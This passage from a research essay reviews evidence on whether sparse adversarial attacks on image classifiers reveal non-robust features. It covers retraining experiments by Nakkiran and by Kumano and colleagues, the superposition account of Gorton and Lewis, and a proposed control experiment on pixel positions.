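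*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment by Eric Wallace, instead describes the wrong labels as passing the first network's behaviour on to the second. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this amounts to their own hypothesis, because a network can pass on useful behaviour only if the attacked patterns are useful. Their example is a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs. If it labels a horse on grass "frog", a new network trained on that label can learn the same association and classify some real frogs correctly.

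People may be able to recognise some of the useful patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) partly explains the retraining result by human-recognisable features in the perturbations. The amount of useful information also varies with the type of attack. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) repeated the test with random labels and universal perturbations, where one fixed change has to work on many pictures. The best new network reached 23.2% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for ordinary dense attacks. We therefore can't assume sparse attacks would do as well as dense ones.

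### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran built dense attacks that fool a network without containing useful features. Each attack changes a picture so that one ResNet18 predicts the wrong label while ten other ResNet18s, trained from different random starts, keep predicting the true one. This discourages changes that would push all the networks toward the wrong label. He compared the attack with PGD, the standard dense attack, on CIFAR-10, limiting changes to 8/255 per colour value. For the retraining test, he gave each picture the next label in the list.

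| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Retrained network's accuracy, correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Retrained network's accuracy, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's pictures learned to assign the shifted labels to the visible objects and did not use the attack's changes. When the limit was instead on the total size of the change, training on PGD's pictures gave 33.2% accuracy on correct labels, and training on his gave 2.8%. Two attacks can therefore fool the same network about equally often even though only one makes changes that help much in classifying ordinary pictures.

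He also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data has a perfectly robust solution. The task was to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But after a ResNet18 was trained on 10,000 pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test picture. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the weakness came from overfitting.

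Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some attacks exploit useful features, so fixing bugs will not remove every weakness. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for a link between transfer and useful features, since his attacks did not fool other networks, and networks trained on them learned nothing useful. In their original paper, network designs that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also easier to fool with attacks made for the first network. This link gives some reason to expect that sparse attacks, which transfer poorly, contain few useful features.

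### Interference between features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a mechanism for these failures. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activity, and when there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles. Activating one feature then slightly activates others:

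unwanted activation of feature j = Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i, and ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩ measures how much the directions of features i and j overlap. On ordinary pictures, few features are active, so their overlaps contribute a small total that the network can learn to suppress. An attacker can make many small contributions add up. If 100 features each overlap with "fur" by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.2 activates "fur" by 1, even though each contributes only 0.01.

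Gorton and Lewis tested this first in small models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. They varied the amount of superposition across 30 models by changing how many features were active in the training data. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, apart from a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In a pair of models they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the non-robust one.

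The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features. The autoencoders reconstructed activity in robust ResNet18s more accurately than in standard ones, which suggests that the robust networks have less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that these measures are proxies for superposition and that other causes may contribute to the results.

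All of these attacks were dense, so predicting what happens when only a few pixels change means extrapolating. In a first layer with 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, moved one pixel at a time, an interior pixel affects 576 outputs. Changing one pixel to an extreme colour could therefore disturb many features at once. However, ten pixels give the attacker only 30 colour values to adjust, compared with 3,072 in a dense attack on CIFAR-10. The attacker could not tune each interfering feature separately and would need to find pixels where a single change pushes many of them in a direction that helps the attack.

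If so, an attacked pixel need not contain anything typical of either label. Its position would depend on which features are active nearby and how that network has packed them together. This fits the findings that different networks share few vulnerable pixels and that adversarial training leaves fewer of them, but the general idea that networks have weak points fits both findings equally well.

A more specific test would count active features after a successful sparse attack, and again after moving the same colours to places where they don't flip the label. If superposition explains the attack, features that overlap with the wrong label's features should be more active when the attack succeeds. The retraining test can't establish whether attacked pixels carry non-robust features, because Gorton and Lewis also explain its results by suggesting that attacks contain interfering combinations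 of useful circuits.

### The argument for sparse attacks

To conclude that attacked pixels show where a network's non-robust features are, we need four premises:

1. Some patterns predict the label on ordinary pictures but can be reversed by changing a few pixels.
2. The network uses these patterns.
3. The sparse attack succeeds by reversing them.
4. The patterns lie at the positions that the attack changes.

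Patterns of the required kind plausibly exist. For example, a blue pixel near the top of a picture is weak evidence for "plane", and an attacker can recolour it. Patterns that cover small areas can also be fragile. Changing one pixel completely can shift the average of a 3 by 3 patch by 0.11, over 100 times the shift it can cause in the average of a 32 by 32 picture.

The evidence that networks use patterns that sparse attacks can reverse is mostly indirect. As Ilyas and colleagues stress, ordinary training rewards any pattern that helps predict the label, and their retraining results show that networks learn patterns that dense attacks can reverse. The comparison between average brightness and a single pixel shows why sparse attacks may reverse different ones. The small pixel subsets of Carter and colleagues are more direct evidence, since new networks could learn from them, but those subsets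 preserved a prediction when the other pixels were masked and did not come from an attack.

Whether a sparse attack reverses useful patterns, rather than exploiting a quirk of one network, is a question that retraining can address directly.

### Retraining on sparse attacks

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, ran the retraining experiment with sparse attacks. At each step, their attack adds the pixel with the largest gradient to the set of pixels it can change, then adjusts every pixel in that set. It can change at most 10 pixels for MNIST, 35 for Fashion-MNIST and 150 for CIFAR-10, with no limit on the size of each change. They used a six-layer convolutional network for the first two datasets and a much larger WideResNet for CIFAR-10.

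The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test pictures. The dense attacks limited the total size of the change. The last column is for sparse attacks added to random noise instead of real pictures.

| Dataset | Sparse, random labels | Sparse, fixed labels | Dense, random labels | Dense, fixed labels | Sparse, on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.4% | 0.71% | 92.9% | 38.4% | 33.2% |
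| Fashion-MNIST | 10.5% | 1.31% | 54.8% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.9% | 16.8% | 77.1% | 42.8% | 9.87% |

Kumano and colleagues conclude that even sparse changes contain enough information about the classes for a network to generalise. The 54.9% on CIFAR-10 is weaker support for this than it looks, because it comes from random labels, where robust features can leak in. The risk is probably greater here than in the original experiment, because the attack can give its pixels any colour and could add a visible piece of the target class.

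With fixed labels, CIFAR-10 accuracy after training on the sparse changes falls to 16.8%. A network that learned only the visible objects would score close to zero, as Nakkiran's networks did at 2.5% and 2.8%. The new network therefore seems to have learned something useful from the sparse changes, though much less than from the dense ones. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was about 1%, so the network learned mainly from the visible digit or item of clothing.

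The tests on noise have no objects in the background picture to mislead the classifier. On MNIST, changing ten pixels per picture was enough for 33.2% accuracy, but those pixels may have drawn part of a digit, as StrAttack did when it turned a 4 into a 3. Part of a digit would be useful evidence of the class, but not a hidden pattern. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on noise was no better than guessing for both sparse and dense attacks, so the failure is not specific to sparse changes.

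The CIFAR-10 budget is also large. Kumano and colleagues do not state whether their 150 "pixels" are positions or single colour values, so an attack that used the full budget could change between 5% and 15% of the positions. CornerSearch, by contrast, needed a median of two pixels to fool a different CIFAR-10 network. An attack that keeps changing pixels long after the label has flipped may add evidence for the target class that a minimal attack would not include.

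An experiment on artificial data shows how much the budget matters. It used two classes of random pictures, each picture made of 10,000 grey pixels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Pixels changed, at most | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 4 | 58% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 500 | 93% |

Kumano and colleagues also explain mathematically why sparse changes can contain class information. For a network with one hidden layer, trained on pictures that are nearly at right angles to one another (as vectors of pixel values), the boundary between the two classes is flat. Its direction is a weighted sum of the training pictures:

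w = Σₙ λₙ yₙ xₙ

Here xₙ is a training picture, yₙ its label and λₙ a positive weight. A dense attack adds a multiple of w to the picture, and a sparse attack adds only the entries of w with the largest magnitude. The sparse change is therefore part of a weighted sum of training pictures, and a new network can learn from it.

However, w is the same for every picture, so in this theory the attack changes the same positions wherever the object is. The theory may explain why the changes carry class information, but it can't explain why an attack picks the head of a particular goose. It also assumes that the number of changed pixels grows in proportion to picture size, which excludes an attack limited to ten pixels at any resolution. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* extends the general approach to wide two-layer networks and any data distribution.

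Kumano and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the features in the pixel changes are robust or non-robust. Their CIFAR-10 result with fixed labels modestly supports the premise that sparse attacks reverse useful patterns, at least when the attack can change many pixels.

### Whether the positions matter

Even if a sparse attack reverses a useful pattern, that pattern may not lie in the pixels the attack changed. Suppose a network has a filter for eyes that responds to a bright dot surrounded by darker pixels, and a later layer keeps only the filter's strongest response anywhere in the picture. This feature can help the network recognize animals in ordinary pictures because animals have eyes, but an attacker can trigger it with one white pixel on a dark wall. The attack would exploit a real, non-robust feature of animals, but the pixel's position would show only where the wall was dark.

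The retraining experiment has the same ambiguity. A new network could learn that scattered blue pixels mean "plane" without learning anything from their positions. Kumano and colleagues did not include a control for this, but researchers could add one by training on five versions of the same pictures, all with fixed wrong labels:

| Version | Positions | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | From the attack | From the attack |
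| Scattered | Random, new for each picture | From the attack |
| Shifted | The whole support moved together | From the attack |
| Recoloured | From the attack | Random |
| Unattacked | None changed | None changed |

The unattacked version would give the baseline, which should be close to zero. If a new network learned as much from the scattered version as from the original attack, the information would be in the pixels' colours, not their positions. If it learned much more from the original, the positions would matter, and the shifted version would help to show whether the network had learned the pixels' arrangement or their place in the picture. High accuracy with random colours would mean that the positions alone were enough to predict the label.

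The random positions should lie at the same distances from the centre as the original ones, and the experiment should cover budgets from one pixel to 150. Researchers should also retrain with a different network design, so that the new network is less likely to repeat the first one's quirks.

Running the same comparison with CornerSearch or Sparse-RS would show whether the result depends on Kumano and colleagues' rule of picking pixels by gradient.
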